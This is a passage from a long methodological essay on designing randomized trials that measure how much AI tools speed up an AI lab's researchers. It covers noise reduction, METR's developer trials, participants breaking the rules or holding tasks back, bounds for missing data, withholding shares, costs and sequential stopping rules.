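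The analyst also has to estimate how much speedups vary between trials, and two or three trials provide little evidence of that. Until the lab has run perhaps six, the prior for this variation will largely determine how much weight the analysis gives old trials. Pooling would suit a lab that repeats a small trial with every new AI model, but it can't fix a single trial that was too small.

### Why the savings overlap

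Several of these methods remove the same noise, so their savings can't simply be multiplied. Suppose the example lab adjusts for past output, which has a correlation of 0.7 with current output, and for managers' ratings, which have a correlation of 0.6. Used alone, these adjustments would leave 51% and 64% of the variance, respectively. Multiplying those figures, which ignores any overlap between the two, would suggest that 33% remains and that the trial could detect a 1.20× speedup.

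But managers give high ratings to people who have produced a lot. For two covariates with correlations r₁ and r₂ with the outcome and r₁₂ with each other:

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

If r₁₂ is 0.6, R² is 0.54, so 46% of the variance remains and the minimum detectable speedup is about 1.25×. Adding the ratings barely improves on the 1.26× detectable with past output alone.

Two methods can remove the same noise, so using both may help little or not at all. A crossover trial already compares people with themselves, so if past output predicts a person's output equally well in both periods, adjusting for it reduces noise no further. Similarly, pairing tasks by forecast and then including the same forecasts in a regression reduces noise little more than doing either alone.

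The lab can measure the combined reduction in noise by simulating the trial on old records. The analyst picks a past date, assigns people at random to imaginary conditions, runs the planned analysis and repeats this a few thousand times. Since the conditions are imaginary, any effect the analysis finds is due to chance, and the standard deviation of the estimates is the standard error the design would have had. This also accounts for long good and bad spells, which are easy to mishandle in a formula. According to *Serial-correlation-robust power calculation for the analysis-of-covariance estimator*, one earlier procedure for trials that adjust for past output gave the wrong power on real data because it mishandled shocks that affect everyone in a period.

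The rehearsal will probably overstate the trial's power somewhat, because everyone in the recent records had AI, and taking it away from half the staff will make their output harder to predict.

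## Refusals, rule-breaking and dropped tasks

A rehearsal on old records can't show how people will react to losing AI. Some will refuse to take part, some will use AI anyway, and some will avoid or abandon the tasks they would have to do without it. METR doesn't trust the result of its second trial because of refusals and missing tasks, even though that trial had more than three times as many tasks as the first.

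### METR's late-2025 trial

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the second trial, which began in August 2025 and used the same basic procedure as the first. The data cover more than 800 tasks by 57 developers in 143 code repositories. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

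| Group | Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval | As a speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84× |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22× |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04× |

Weighting the two late-2025 estimates by their precision gives a change of about −6%, with an interval from −16% to +5%. TFD also got 6% from a single regression on all the published data. The combined standard error is about 0.058, compared with 0.079 in the first trial, so the second trial would be more accurate if chance were the only source of error.

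METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speedup has grown. More developers than before said they would not do half their work without AI, even when paid to work on tasks of their own choosing, so the trial lacked the people who expected most from AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Another avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

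Some developers also finished fewer of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none. METR considers this problem, and the difficulty of timing people who run several agents, less serious than the people and tasks missing from the study.

The pay cut probably made the selection worse. METR thinks rising expectations of AI mattered more, but pay fell while AI was improving, so the trial can't separate the two effects.

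METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true speedup. This assumes that AI helps most where people expect it to, but in METR's first trial the programmers were wrong even about the direction of the effect. Expectations do seem somewhat informative, since TFD's reanalysis found larger savings on tasks where developers had predicted them. TFD also roughly accounted for the missing data by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled those with the largest effects in the sample. This raised the estimated time saving from 6% to 20%, a 1.25× speedup. But if developers kept out most tasks with 10× speedups, like the one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI, the remaining data can't show how much those tasks matter.

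The problem is likely to get worse, because people will be more reluctant to give up AI as they come to believe it adds more value to their work. In METR's survey of technical workers, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027.

### Rule-breaking dilutes the effect

Suppose the example lab's researchers use AI on 90% of the tasks where the rules allow it and on 10% of the tasks where the rules forbid it. The difference in AI use between the two conditions, written c, is 0.8. If using AI has a log speedup of δ, the average log times in the two conditions differ by only cδ. Putting cδ in place of δ in the task formula gives:

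N = (5.6σ/(cδ))² = (5.6σ/δ)² / c²

The trial therefore needs 1/c² times as many tasks as it would with perfect compliance. When c is 0.8, it needs 1.56 times as many, so detecting a 1.2× speedup takes about 560 tasks instead of 360. The last column of the table shows a parallel trial that already includes all 300 researchers, so the lab has no more people to add.

| Difference in AI use (c) | Sample needed | Tasks to detect 1.2× | How a true 2× looks | Minimum detectable speedup, parallel trial |
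|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1× | 360 | 2.00× | 1.38× |
| 0.9 | 1.2× | 450 | 1.87× | 1.43× |
| 0.8 | 1.6× | 560 | 1.74× | 1.50× |
| 0.7 | 2.0× | 740 | 1.62× | 1.59× |
| 0.5 | 4.0× | 1,440 | 1.41× | 1.91× |

Economists call the relationship between take-up and the sample a trial needs the inverse-square rule. If only 10% of the people offered something in a trial use it, and nobody in the control group does, the trial needs 100 times the sample it would need if everyone offered it used it, according to *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited* on the World Bank blog Development Impact.

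A c of 0.7 is realistic even for a short task. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve online, with or without a chatbot built into the page. The session took about 21 minutes. Of those offered the chatbot, 84% used it. The researchers told the others not to seek outside help, but an estimated 13% of them used AI anyway. These rates make c about 0.71, which doubles the sample needed.

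The software recorded who left the page and saved each person's answer every minute to help catch rule-breakers. Some answers contained direct evidence of AI use, such as pieces of a chatbot conversation. Others suddenly grew by about as much as answers did when participants with the chatbot pasted in its text. Cruces and colleagues could not have caught anyone who read an answer on a phone and reworded it, so the true figure may be higher.

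METR's trials measured the effect of having AI available. Developers who used AI when it was forbidden diluted that effect, but those who chose not to use it when it was allowed did not. A lab that wants to measure the effect of using AI has to count both as dilution.

The 1/c² rule also assumes that rule-breaking is unrelated to how much AI helps, but people will be most tempted to cheat where it helps most. Suppose AI makes a fifth of tasks 5× as fast and the rest 1.2× as fast, a geometric mean of 1.60×. If researchers secretly use AI on all the 5× tasks, c is still 0.8, and under the rule the trial should show a speedup of 1.45×. It will actually show 1.16×, because only the 1.2× tasks still differ between the conditions. Detecting the effect would take ten times as many tasks as with full compliance, rather than the 1.56 times given by the rule.

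### What practitioners do about cheating

One of the 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected much more cheating than in drug trials, because patients in a control group usually can't get the drug. Others suggested giving the control group restricted laptops, blocking AI sites on the network, and scheduling the two groups at different times. An amnesty after the study would let participants admit to breaking the rules without penalty.

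Several of them thought incentives to comply were important and monitoring was not enough by itself. But the usual way to make participants work as hard as they would in real life is to reward good results, and Paskov and colleagues note that this also gives people without AI a reason to cheat. Researchers at a lab already have that reason, since their careers depend on what they produce.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological capabilities, says that evaluators usually can't prevent every breach. It recommends that they monitor compliance, for example by issuing devices with monitoring tools, and report the measures they took. An AI lab is unusually well placed to monitor its researchers because it controls their access to its own models and has logs of who used them. But it can't easily see what they do on personal accounts, or whether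 a colleague runs a prompt for them. If teammates run prompts for each other, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing a unit of randomization that contains the spillover, such as the team.

### Missing tasks and people bias the estimate

More data can make up for diluted effects, but not for tasks that researchers leave out of the trial. Suppose AI makes 180 of the example lab's 600 weekly tasks 5× as fast and the other 420 tasks 1.2× as fast. The average log speedup is 0.61, which corresponds to a 1.84× speedup. If researchers leave the 5× tasks off their lists because they don't want to do them by hand, the trial measures only the 1.2× speedup.

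| Tasks in the trial | Expected estimate | 95% interval | Contains the true 1.84×? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.20× | 0.74× to 1.95× | Yes |
| 420 (one week) | 1.20× | 1.07× to 1.35× | No |
| 4,200 (ten weeks) | 1.20× | 1.16× to 1.25× | No |

The smallest trial's interval contains the true value only because it is so wide. Ten weeks of data would produce a very narrow interval centered on the wrong value.

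The bias is smaller if only some people hold tasks back. METR makes this point about its own trial, where this selection seemed to affect a minority of developers and tasks. If 40% of the example lab's researchers held back all their 5× tasks and the others held back none, the trial's estimate would be 1.61×.

Refusals have a similar effect. With the assumed spread of 0.4 in log speedup and an average speedup of 1.5×, the trial's estimate would fall to 1.30× if the fifth of the staff who gain most from AI refused to take part, and to 1.09× if the top half refused. Because people only roughly know their own speedup, the real bias would be smaller. If the correlation between reluctance and actual benefit were 0.5, losing the most reluctant fifth would lower the estimate only to 1.40×.

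When people refuse or hold tasks back before the coin flip, the estimate is still correct for the people and tasks that remain. A lab could accurately report 1.2× as the speedup on work its researchers were willing to do by hand. Abandoning tasks after the coin flip is more damaging, because the two conditions no longer contain similar work. If AI makes every task 1.5× as fast but researchers abandon the longest fifth of the tasks they have to do without it, the trial will show only 1.21×.

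A difference in completion rates between the conditions is a warning sign of bias. In the Argentine experiment, 35% of participants never finished, but completion rates were similar in the AI group (64%) and the control group (66%). Cruces and colleagues also found that those who finished had similar backgrounds in both groups, so the dropouts probably caused little bias. In METR's trial, by contrast, some developers were less likely to finish tasks without AI.

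### Getting the missing work into the trial

METR listed six ways to continue its research. It could run shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay. It could assign everyone fixed tasks, so that nobody can hold any back, or randomize developers instead of tasks. It could also use better questionnaires, tests of what AI agents can do alone, and observational data such as agent transcripts and GitHub records, which show Claude Code writing about 4% of commits. These last three don't require anyone to work without AI, but they lack a randomized comparison.

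A lab could draw tasks from its existing work queue, an option that isn't on METR's list. It could randomize every item that was open in its project tracker on a date before the staff heard about the trial. This would include the 180 tasks with a 5× speedup. Some researchers would still refuse to do them by hand, but the lab would at least know how many tasks were missing and what they involved.

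Much research never enters a queue, though. Someone who gets a surprising result may spend days following it up without filing a task. Once people know that the trial draws its tasks from the queue, they may also stop adding the ones they most want AI for. The lab can check for this by having an AI model forecast how much time AI would save on each new task, then comparing the forecasts for tasks added before and after the announcement.

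Researchers are less likely to refuse short periods without AI, since someone who would never give it up for three months may agree to a week. But short periods have the drawbacks described for crossover trials, such as making it easy to postpone hard tasks.

Higher pay may also help, but probably less for a lab's own staff than for outside developers. A researcher who is 5× as fast with AI would get a fifth as much done without it, and a bonus wouldn't stop their projects from falling behind. *A shockingly high number of developers say they would pick unlimited AI* (Hale, 2026) reports on developers who would choose unlimited AI access over a 10% raise. Any bonus should reward following the rules, because a bonus for output would encourage cheating.

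Unlike METR, a lab can also make participation part of the job. Researchers who would have refused might then break the rules, which the lab can only partly measure, or resent the trial, which it can't measure at all. Those who resent it may work slowly when they don't have AI, which would make AI look better than it is. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommended using phased rollouts instead, since companies often can't give everyone a new tool at once anyway.

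### Analyzing a trial in which people broke the rules

The safest analysis, called intention-to-treat, compares tasks by assigned condition, whether or not people followed the rules. It underestimates the effect of using AI, but the alternatives can be much worse. Suppose AI makes every task 1.5 times as fast, and researchers secretly use it on the 20% of no-AI tasks that would have taken them longest without it.

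| Analysis | Estimated speedup |
|---|---|
| Compare all tasks by assigned condition | 1.38× |
| Leave out the tasks where people broke the rules | 1.21× |
| Count those tasks as AI tasks | 1.04× |
| Divide the assigned-condition log speedup by c | 1.50× |

Excluding rule-breakers' tasks removes the longest work from only one condition. Some practitioners recommended excluding rule-breakers' data and offering an amnesty, partly to identify whose data to exclude, but the confessions would be more useful for estimating c.

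The last row of the table gives an estimate for compliers, meaning the people or tasks for which assignment changes whether anyone uses AI. As in the Copilot trials, dividing by c scales up the standard error too, so it doesn't restore the lost power. The estimate is valid only if assignment affects task time solely through AI use, which is false if people work more slowly out of resentment. It also leaves out tasks on which people would use AI whatever the rules. In the earlier example, where researchers cheated on all the 5× tasks, the estimate would be 1.2×, although the average for all tasks was 1.60×.

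### Bounds for missing tasks

If researchers abandon some tasks after random assignment, the lab can calculate how far the missing tasks could have shifted the result. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a method for this while studying an American job training program. Wages could be compared only among people with jobs, and the program may have affected who found work.

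Suppose researchers finish all 300 of their AI tasks but only 270 of their 300 no-AI tasks. Without AI, they would have abandoned about 30 of the AI tasks too, but the analyst doesn't know which ones. The analyst gets the highest possible speedup by removing the 30 longest AI tasks and comparing the rest with the 270, and the lowest by removing the 30 shortest instead. The table is for a trial in which the simple comparison of finished tasks shows a 1.5× speedup.

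| Share of no-AI tasks abandoned | Bounds with a spread of 0.62 | Bounds with a spread of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.40× to 1.60× | 1.35× to 1.67× |
| 10% | 1.33× to 1.69× | 1.23× to 1.82× |
| 20% | 1.21× to 1.86× | 1.06× to 2.13× |
| 30% | 1.10× to 2.04× | 0.91× to 2.46× |

These ranges do not include chance error. With a tenth of the no-AI tasks missing, the ranges are already wider than the 95% interval from a week's data, and more weeks of data would not narrow them.

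According to *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020), the method describes only cases whose outcome would be observed under either condition, which here means tasks that people would finish with or without AI. It also assumes that anyone who would finish a task without AI would finish it with AI too. This assumption could fail if AI leads someone to try an approach that doesn't work and they give up. Okamoto (2023), in *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds*, notes that the assumption is sometimes doubtful, and that many people find the bounds too wide to be informative even when it holds.

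Lee's method can't correct for tasks that researchers held back before the coin flip, because those are missing from both conditions. If the lab knows from its queue that 30% of its tasks are missing, it can assume a range of speedups for them. With a speedup of 1.2× on the measured tasks and anything from 1× to 10× on the missing ones, the geometric mean lies between 1.14× and 2.27×.

To narrow that range, the lab could choose 40 of the held-back tasks at random, flip a coin for each to decide whether AI is allowed, and offer researchers whatever incentives are needed to get all 40 done as assigned. Researchers would have to do about 20 of them by hand. Combined with one week's data on the 420 ordinary tasks, those 40 would give an estimate centered on the true 1.84×, with an interval from about 1.6× to 2.1×.

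## Choosing how long to run, how much to withhold and what it costs

If 30 volunteers log 60 tasks a week between them, half without AI, the trial needs about six weeks to detect a 1.2× speedup and 22 weeks to detect 1.1×. If all 300 of the example lab's researchers log their tasks instead, and AI is withheld from only 5% of those tasks, the trial can detect a 1.2× speedup in just over three weeks. Detecting 1.2× this way takes only about 95 tasks without AI, compared with about 180 in the volunteer trial.

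Even if the lab picked the 30 volunteers at random, the trial could not detect a gain below about 1.21× for the whole staff, however long it ran, because people differ in how much they gain from AI.

### Why a small share is enough

With n₀ tasks done without AI and n₁ done with it, the estimated log speedup has a variance of:

σ²/n₀ + σ²/n₁

In an even split the two terms are equal. If AI tasks are plentiful, the second term almost disappears, and the trial needs only about half as many no-AI tasks for the same precision. For a share q of tasks without AI, the number of no-AI tasks needed to detect a log speedup of δ is:

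n₀ = 7.84σ² / (δ² × (1 − q))

For a 1.2× speedup, that is about 91/(1 − q).

| Share of tasks without AI | No-AI tasks needed | All tasks needed | Time with 300 researchers | How often each person loses AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 180 | 360 | 3 days | Every week |
| 20% | 113 | 570 | 5 days | Every 2 to 3 weeks |
| 10% | 101 | 1,010 | 1.7 weeks | Every 5 weeks |
| 5% | 95 | 1,910 | 3.2 weeks | Every 10 weeks |
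| 1% | 92 | 9,160 | 15 weeks | About once a year |

Statisticians usually recommend an even split because it needs the fewest participants in total. *Does nirsevimab prevent lower respiratory infections caused by respiratory syncytial virus?*, a review of an infant antibody trial, puts the increase at 12% for a 2:1 split and 33% for a 3:1 split. At 9:1, according to *Ready for Safe Cancer Treatment (RESET)*, a surgical trial protocol, the same number of participants provides 36% as much information as an even split would. These penalties matter in patient trials because each extra patient costs money, but at the example lab, researchers would have done the 1,810 AI tasks in the 5% design in the same way without a trial.

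They do have to forecast each task and record its hours, which isn't quite free. *Global Economy, Markets and Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, quotes a rule for choosing the cheapest split when the two conditions have different costs:

n₁/n₀ = √(c₀/c₁) × σ₁/σ₀

Here c is the cost per task and σ is the spread in each condition. Suppose a task takes 20 hours with AI and the trial adds ten minutes of paperwork to every task. At a speedup of 1.2×, a task without AI adds four hours of work plus the paperwork, 25 times the time added by a task with AI. The most efficient split is then five AI tasks for each no-AI task. The ratio rises to 11 to one at 2× and 19 to one at 4×, where 5% of tasks are done without AI. A lab that already keeps good task records can withhold AI from an even smaller share.

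METR, by contrast, paid participants for their hours in both conditions. If AI makes people four times as fast, a no-AI task costs four times as much in wages, and the cheapest way to reach a given statistical power is to run two AI tasks for every no-AI task. This saves only 10% compared with an even split.

When only a small share of tasks is done without AI, the result depends heavily on the times for those tasks. *Is 1:1 Always Most Powerful?* (2025) points out that an even split gives the most power only when both groups vary equally. If log task times have a spread of 1.0 without AI and 0.62 with it, the 5% design needs about 240 no-AI tasks instead of 95, and eight weeks instead of three.

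A low chance of losing AI should also make people less inclined to hold tasks back. The METR developer who avoided submitting tasks that needed two hours with AI and 20 by hand faced an expected 11 hours of work per task at even odds. With a 5% chance of losing AI, the expected time would be 2.9 hours. That may still be too much for some people, but it is far easier to accept than giving up AI for half their work.

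### Withholding from 5% of people

Withholding AI from 5% of people gives much less statistical power than withholding it from 5% of tasks. With 15 researchers working without AI and 285 with it, the standard error of the difference in log output is √(1/15 + 1/285), or 0.26, and the minimum detectable speedup is about 2.1×. Adjusting for past output lowers this to 1.7× if past output has a correlation of 0.7 with output during the trial.

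A longer trial reduces the uncertainty from differences between tasks, because each week brings new ones. It does much less to reduce the uncertainty from differences between people, because the lab keeps measuring the same 15. Li and Yu (2024), in *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments*, report the same pattern at YouTube. Across 500 experiments, running for 14 days instead of one narrowed the confidence interval for the number of daily users by only 24%, because the same people tend to visit every day. The interval for crashes, which are less tied to particular people, narrowed by 58%. With new users each day, the intervals would have narrowed by 73%.

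The example lab's correlation between a person's periods is 0.64, so running the trial longer can never shrink the interval below 80% of its starting width. If the same 15 people went without AI for a full year, or 13 four-week periods, the lab could still detect only speedups of 1.83× or more. If a different 15 lost AI each period, 195 people would have gone without it by the end of the year. Comparing each person's period without AI with their other periods would then lower the minimum detectable speedup to about 1.13×, if carryover is small.

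### The cost in researcher time

Suppose tasks take 20 hours on average with AI, and AI makes people s times as fast. A task without AI then takes 20s hours, so withholding AI costs 20(s − 1) extra hours. The number of no-AI tasks needed to detect the speedup is proportional to 1/(ln s)². The cost of detecting it therefore varies as:

(s − 1) / (ln s)²

This expression falls until s is about 4.9, then rises slowly. Below that point, larger speedups reduce the number of tasks needed faster than they raise the cost per task.

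The number of tasks needed to estimate a speedup, s, to a fixed precision doesn't depend on how large the speedup is, so the time lost by withholding AI grows in proportion to s − 1. To estimate the speedup to within 10%, the 5% design needs about 170 no-AI tasks, which takes nearly six weeks.

| True speedup | No-AI tasks needed to detect it | Extra hours to detect it | Extra hours to estimate it within 10% |
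|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 350 | 700 | 340 |
| 1.2× | 95 | 380 | 680 |
| 1.5× | 19 | 190 | 1,700 |
| 2× | 7 | 130 | 3,400 |
| 3× | 3 | 105 | 6,800 |
| 5× | 1 | 98 | 13,700 |

The trial designs in the bottom rows of the detection columns aren't practical, because a trial with only one no-AI task wouldn't be credible. At Kwa's central figure of 2.5×, an estimate within 10% would take about 5,100 hours, or two and a half years of one researcher's time. An estimate within 20% would take about 1,400 hours.

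Withholding AI from a share q of tasks takes up roughly q(s − 1) of the staff's time, where s is the speedup from AI. If q is 5%, that is 1% of their time at a speedup of 1.2×, 5% at 2× and 20% at 5×. At 5×, the no-AI tasks would take so long that researchers would finish fewer tasks each week, and the six-week trial would take nearly seven weeks. Some researchers would also still be working on no-AI tasks well after the last coin flip, because a task that takes 20 hours with AI would take 100 hours without it, which is two and a half weeks of work.

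### Fixed costs and delays to important projects

Much of a trial's cost doesn't depend on its size. The biology trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and most of that was fixed. The trial needed four people's dedicated attention for more than a year. A trial on a lab's ordinary work should be much cheaper because there is no laboratory to equip and nobody to recruit from outside, but somebody still has to write the rules, build the randomizer, check compliance and analyze the results.

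If we assume that setting up a trial takes 1,000 hours, a trial to detect an effect of 1.2× uses 1,380 hours, of which only 380 come from working without AI. Doubling the number of no-AI tasks would add 28% to the total hours and make the interval 29% narrower. So once a lab has set up a trial, it usually makes sense to make it larger than the minimum.

When colleagues are waiting for a result, withholding AI takes up more staff time than the researcher's own extra hours. Suppose a task takes 20 hours with AI and 40 without, and one no-AI task in ten holds up ten colleagues who can do nothing else for the extra 20 hours. That task loses 220 staff hours instead of 20, which raises the average loss per no-AI task from 20 hours to 40. Idle chips can add a larger loss. If a 20-hour delay to a training run leaves 10,000 chips idle at $2 an hour each, it wastes $400,000, far more than the researcher's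 time is worth.

The lab can let people exempt urgent tasks, but only before the coin flip. The result then covers only work that could wait, so it will understate the speedup if AI helps most in emergencies. The lab should count the exempt tasks and record their forecasts, and it may want to limit how many each person can claim.

### New models during the trial

A longer trial gathers more tasks, but the AI may change during the trial. METR notes that four new frontier models came out during the biology trial. The Center for Global Development's *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026) found that 741 registered research projects involving AI were planned to last 11.3 months on average, long enough for more than three generations of flagship models. The tested model may no longer be available by the time the results appear.

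The estimate from a withholding trial is therefore an average over several tools. Suppose the speedup starts at 1.5× and its log rises steadily by 0.16 a quarter, the rough figure from Kwa's data. By the end of the volunteers' 22-week trial the speedup would be 1.97×, but the trial's estimate would be about 1.72×. In the time the trial took to reach enough precision to detect a 1.1× effect, the effect itself would have grown by a factor of 1.31.

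If the lab wants to know the speedup at the end of the trial, there is a best length. After T weeks of the 5% design, the average lags behind the current value by half of the growth so far, or 0.16T/26. The chance error has a variance of σ²/(28.5T), since the lab collects 30 no-AI tasks a week. Adding the square of the lag to this variance gives the expected squared error:

(0.16T/26)² + σ²/(28.5T)

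The combined error from lag and chance is smallest at about 5.6 weeks, when the lag is about 3% and the typical chance error is about 5%. For the 30 volunteers, the best length is seven weeks. An analyst could instead fit a straight line through the weekly results and use its value at the end. This removes the lag if growth is steady, but it doubles the standard error.

Of their nine challenges, Paskov and colleagues rate only changes to the AI during a study as specific to language models, and they list keeping the model version fixed as a remedy. That works in a laboratory study, but in the 5% design it would mean keeping 95% of the lab's work on an aging model, which could easily set the lab back more than the withholding does. The lab would do better to record which model people used for each task and, if it can, to fit the trial between two releases, which may be only 60 days apart.

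### One large trial or a permanent program

A lab could also withhold AI from a very small share of tasks all the time and analyze the results every quarter. METR suggests running in-depth trials about twice a year, and mentions a continuous trial that recruits new participants as models come out, though a lab could use its existing staff.

If the example lab permanently withholds AI from 1% of tasks, it collects 78 no-AI tasks a quarter. The standard error of the estimated log speedup is then 0.071, so the lab can detect a speedup as small as 1.22× from one quarter's data. But the lab will probably be more interested in whether the speedup has changed since last quarter. The variances of the two quarterly estimates add, so the smallest detectable change in the log speedup is √2 times the smallest log speedup the lab can detect in a single quarter.

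| Share of tasks permanently without AI | No-AI tasks per quarter | Share of staff time lost at 2× | Detectable speedup in one quarter | Detectable change between two quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78 | 1% | 1.22× | 1.32× |
| 2% | 156 | 2% | 1.15× | 1.22× |
| 3% | 234 | 3% | 1.12× | 1.18× |
| 5% | 390 | 5% | 1.09× | 1.14× |

The lab would need to withhold AI from slightly more than 3% of tasks to detect growth of 1.17× from one quarter to the next, as in Kwa's data. With 1% of tasks withheld, it would miss most such changes. Over four quarters, however, a 1% program could detect a steady trend of about 1.09× a quarter, because the change from the first quarter to the last is three times as large as the change between consecutive quarters.

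If people's speed without AI stayed the same, the analyst could pool the no-AI tasks from every quarter and measure changes using only the AI tasks, of which there are more than 7,700 a quarter. This would cut the standard error of a quarterly change from 0.10 to about 0.01, but the comparison would no longer be randomized. Forecasts of how long work takes by hand will probably drift as people forget what working by hand is like, and any drift would look like a change in the speedup.

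The year's 312 no-AI tasks could instead go into one trial that withholds AI from 5% of tasks for about ten weeks. That trial could detect a speedup as small as 1.11×, and its estimate would be twice as precise as one from any single quarter of the permanent program. However, the result would start to go out of date immediately. If the speedup followed Kwa's trend, its logarithm would have moved by more than four standard errors after one more quarter.

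A large trial is the better choice when the lab has to report a number by a certain date. A lab that wants warning of an acceleration would get more use from a permanent program, which also prevents people from putting off hard tasks until the trial ends. At a withholding rate of 1%, a researcher loses AI only about once a year, so the lab would have to check compliance carefully. Someone who encounters the rule that rarely may forget how it works or decide that one exception won't matter.

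### Stopping early

If AI makes people much faster, the lab will want to end the trial as soon as the answer is clear. But checking the results every week and stopping once they are significant produces too many false positives, because each check is another chance for a random difference to reach significance. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the overall false positive rate is about 14%. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) note in *Always Valid Inference* that somebody who keeps checking forever will eventually get a significant result even if there is no effect.

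Group-sequential methods fix this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes the common versions. With five checks, Pocock's limits require a p-value below about 0.016 every time. The O'Brien-Fleming limits are very strict at first and relax to about 0.04 at the last check. The table shows the smallest estimated speedup that would justify stopping under each set of limits, for a five-week trial that withholds AI from 5% of the example lab's tasks.

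| End of week | No-AI tasks so far | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1.32× | 1.70× |
| 2 | 60 | 1.22× | 1.30× |
| 3 | 90 | 1.18× | 1.19× |
| 4 | 120 | 1.15× | 1.14× |
| 5 | 150 | 1.13× | 1.11× |

Without any early checks, the limit at week five would also be 1.11×, so the O'Brien-Fleming limits make the test almost no stricter if the trial runs to the end. If the true speedup is 2×, the trial has a 92% chance of stopping after one week, which would save 2,400 hours.

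Always-valid intervals are wide enough that an analyst can check the results as often as they like and stop at any time, for any reason. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that Adobe offers its customers. The added flexibility reduces power. In simulations for Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework*, group-sequential tests detected an effect 89% to 93% of the time, compared with 67% to 77% for always-valid methods. Spotify also says that group-sequential limits add a few percent to the largest sample a trial might need, while always-valid intervals can add 50%.

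Group-sequential tests need a realistic planned sample size. When the simulated trials ended with two thirds of the planned sample, their power fell to between 71% and 83%, depending on how much of the permitted false-positive rate was reserved for the final check. The example lab knows roughly how many tasks it logs each week, so a group-sequential test with weekly checks suits it well. A permanent program has no planned end, so always-valid intervals are worth using there even though they are wider.

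With either method, a trial that stops early tends to overestimate the effect, because trials are more likely to stop when chance has raised the estimate. If the true speedup is 1.2× and the lab uses the O'Brien-Fleming limits, about one trial in six would stop at the end of week two, and the average estimate in those trials would be 1.36×.

Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million medical trials modeled on real ones. In those that stopped early for benefit, the true reduction in risk was typically about two thirds of the reported reduction. The exaggeration was much smaller in larger trials that stopped early, and the number of events mattered more than how strict the stopping rule was. *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial* puts the average overestimate in real trials that stopped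 early at about 30%.

A lab that cares about the size of the speedup can avoid most of this bias by stopping when the interval is narrow enough, whatever the estimate is. *Precision-based designs for sequential randomized experiments* (2024) develops such rules. The example lab could announce that it will stop once the 95% interval extends no more than 10% either side of the estimate. With log task times, the width of the interval depends on the number of tasks and the spread of their times, and is almost unrelated to whether the estimate is high or low. The lab also doesn't have to guess σ in advance. If the spread turns out to be 0.8 instead of 0.62, the trial runs for nine or ten weeks instead of six.

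### When precision costs more than it is worth

Advertisers have far more data than a research lab but struggle to measure their returns. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analyzed 25 online advertising experiments by large American retailers and financial firms. The campaigns cost $2.8 million in total, and most reached hundreds of thousands of people or more. The median 95% confidence interval for the return on investment was still about 100 percentage points wide.

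In a typical campaign, the retailer spent 14 cents per person. To earn a 25% return, the ads had to raise average sales by 35 cents per person. Sales per person had a standard deviation of $75, so that increase was 0.0047 standard deviations. An experiment with two million people would probably detect that the ads had some effect, but one with 200,000 would fail to detect any effect 74% of the time.

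It was much harder to tell whether the ads were worth the money. Ten of the 25 experiments could reliably detect whether ads had any effect, but only three could distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. The median retail experiment would have needed 61 times as many people to distinguish a 10% return from breaking even. Lewis and Rao calculate that experiments large enough to give useful answers would often have cost tens of millions of dollars, while the campaigns themselves typically cost less than $100,000.

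The example lab is trying to detect a much larger effect, relative to the noise, than the advertisers were. A 1.2× speedup is 0.29 standard deviations of log task time, about 60 times the advertisers' effect on the same scale. But the lab can run into the same difficulty if it asks whether a particular model is worth what it costs.

Suppose the newest model uses so many chips that it pays for itself only if it makes researchers more than 1.10× as fast as the previous one, and the true figure is 1.17×, a difference of 0.06 in logs. If the lab withholds the new model from 5% of tasks, showing that it pays for itself requires about 830 tasks done without it. That takes 28 weeks, by which time the model will be obsolete. Withholding it from half of all tasks shortens the trial to just over five weeks but loses about 5,400 hours, or 0.45 weeks of the entire staff's work. If the lab went back to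 the old model by mistake, it would lose 6% of its output for the rest of the quarter, or about 0.5 weeks of work. The trial would therefore lose nearly as much work as the mistake it might prevent, and the lab might well have chosen correctly without it.

Lewis and Rao also show that measuring for longer can reduce power. Adding another week helps only if the expected effect in that week is more than half the average effect in the weeks before. They were concerned that the influence of ads fades, but the same arithmetic applies if compliance fades. If researchers follow the rules closely for a month and then start using AI on most of the tasks where they shouldn't, including the later weeks reduces power, and the lab should have stopped sooner.

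## Checking whether a finished trial supports its claim

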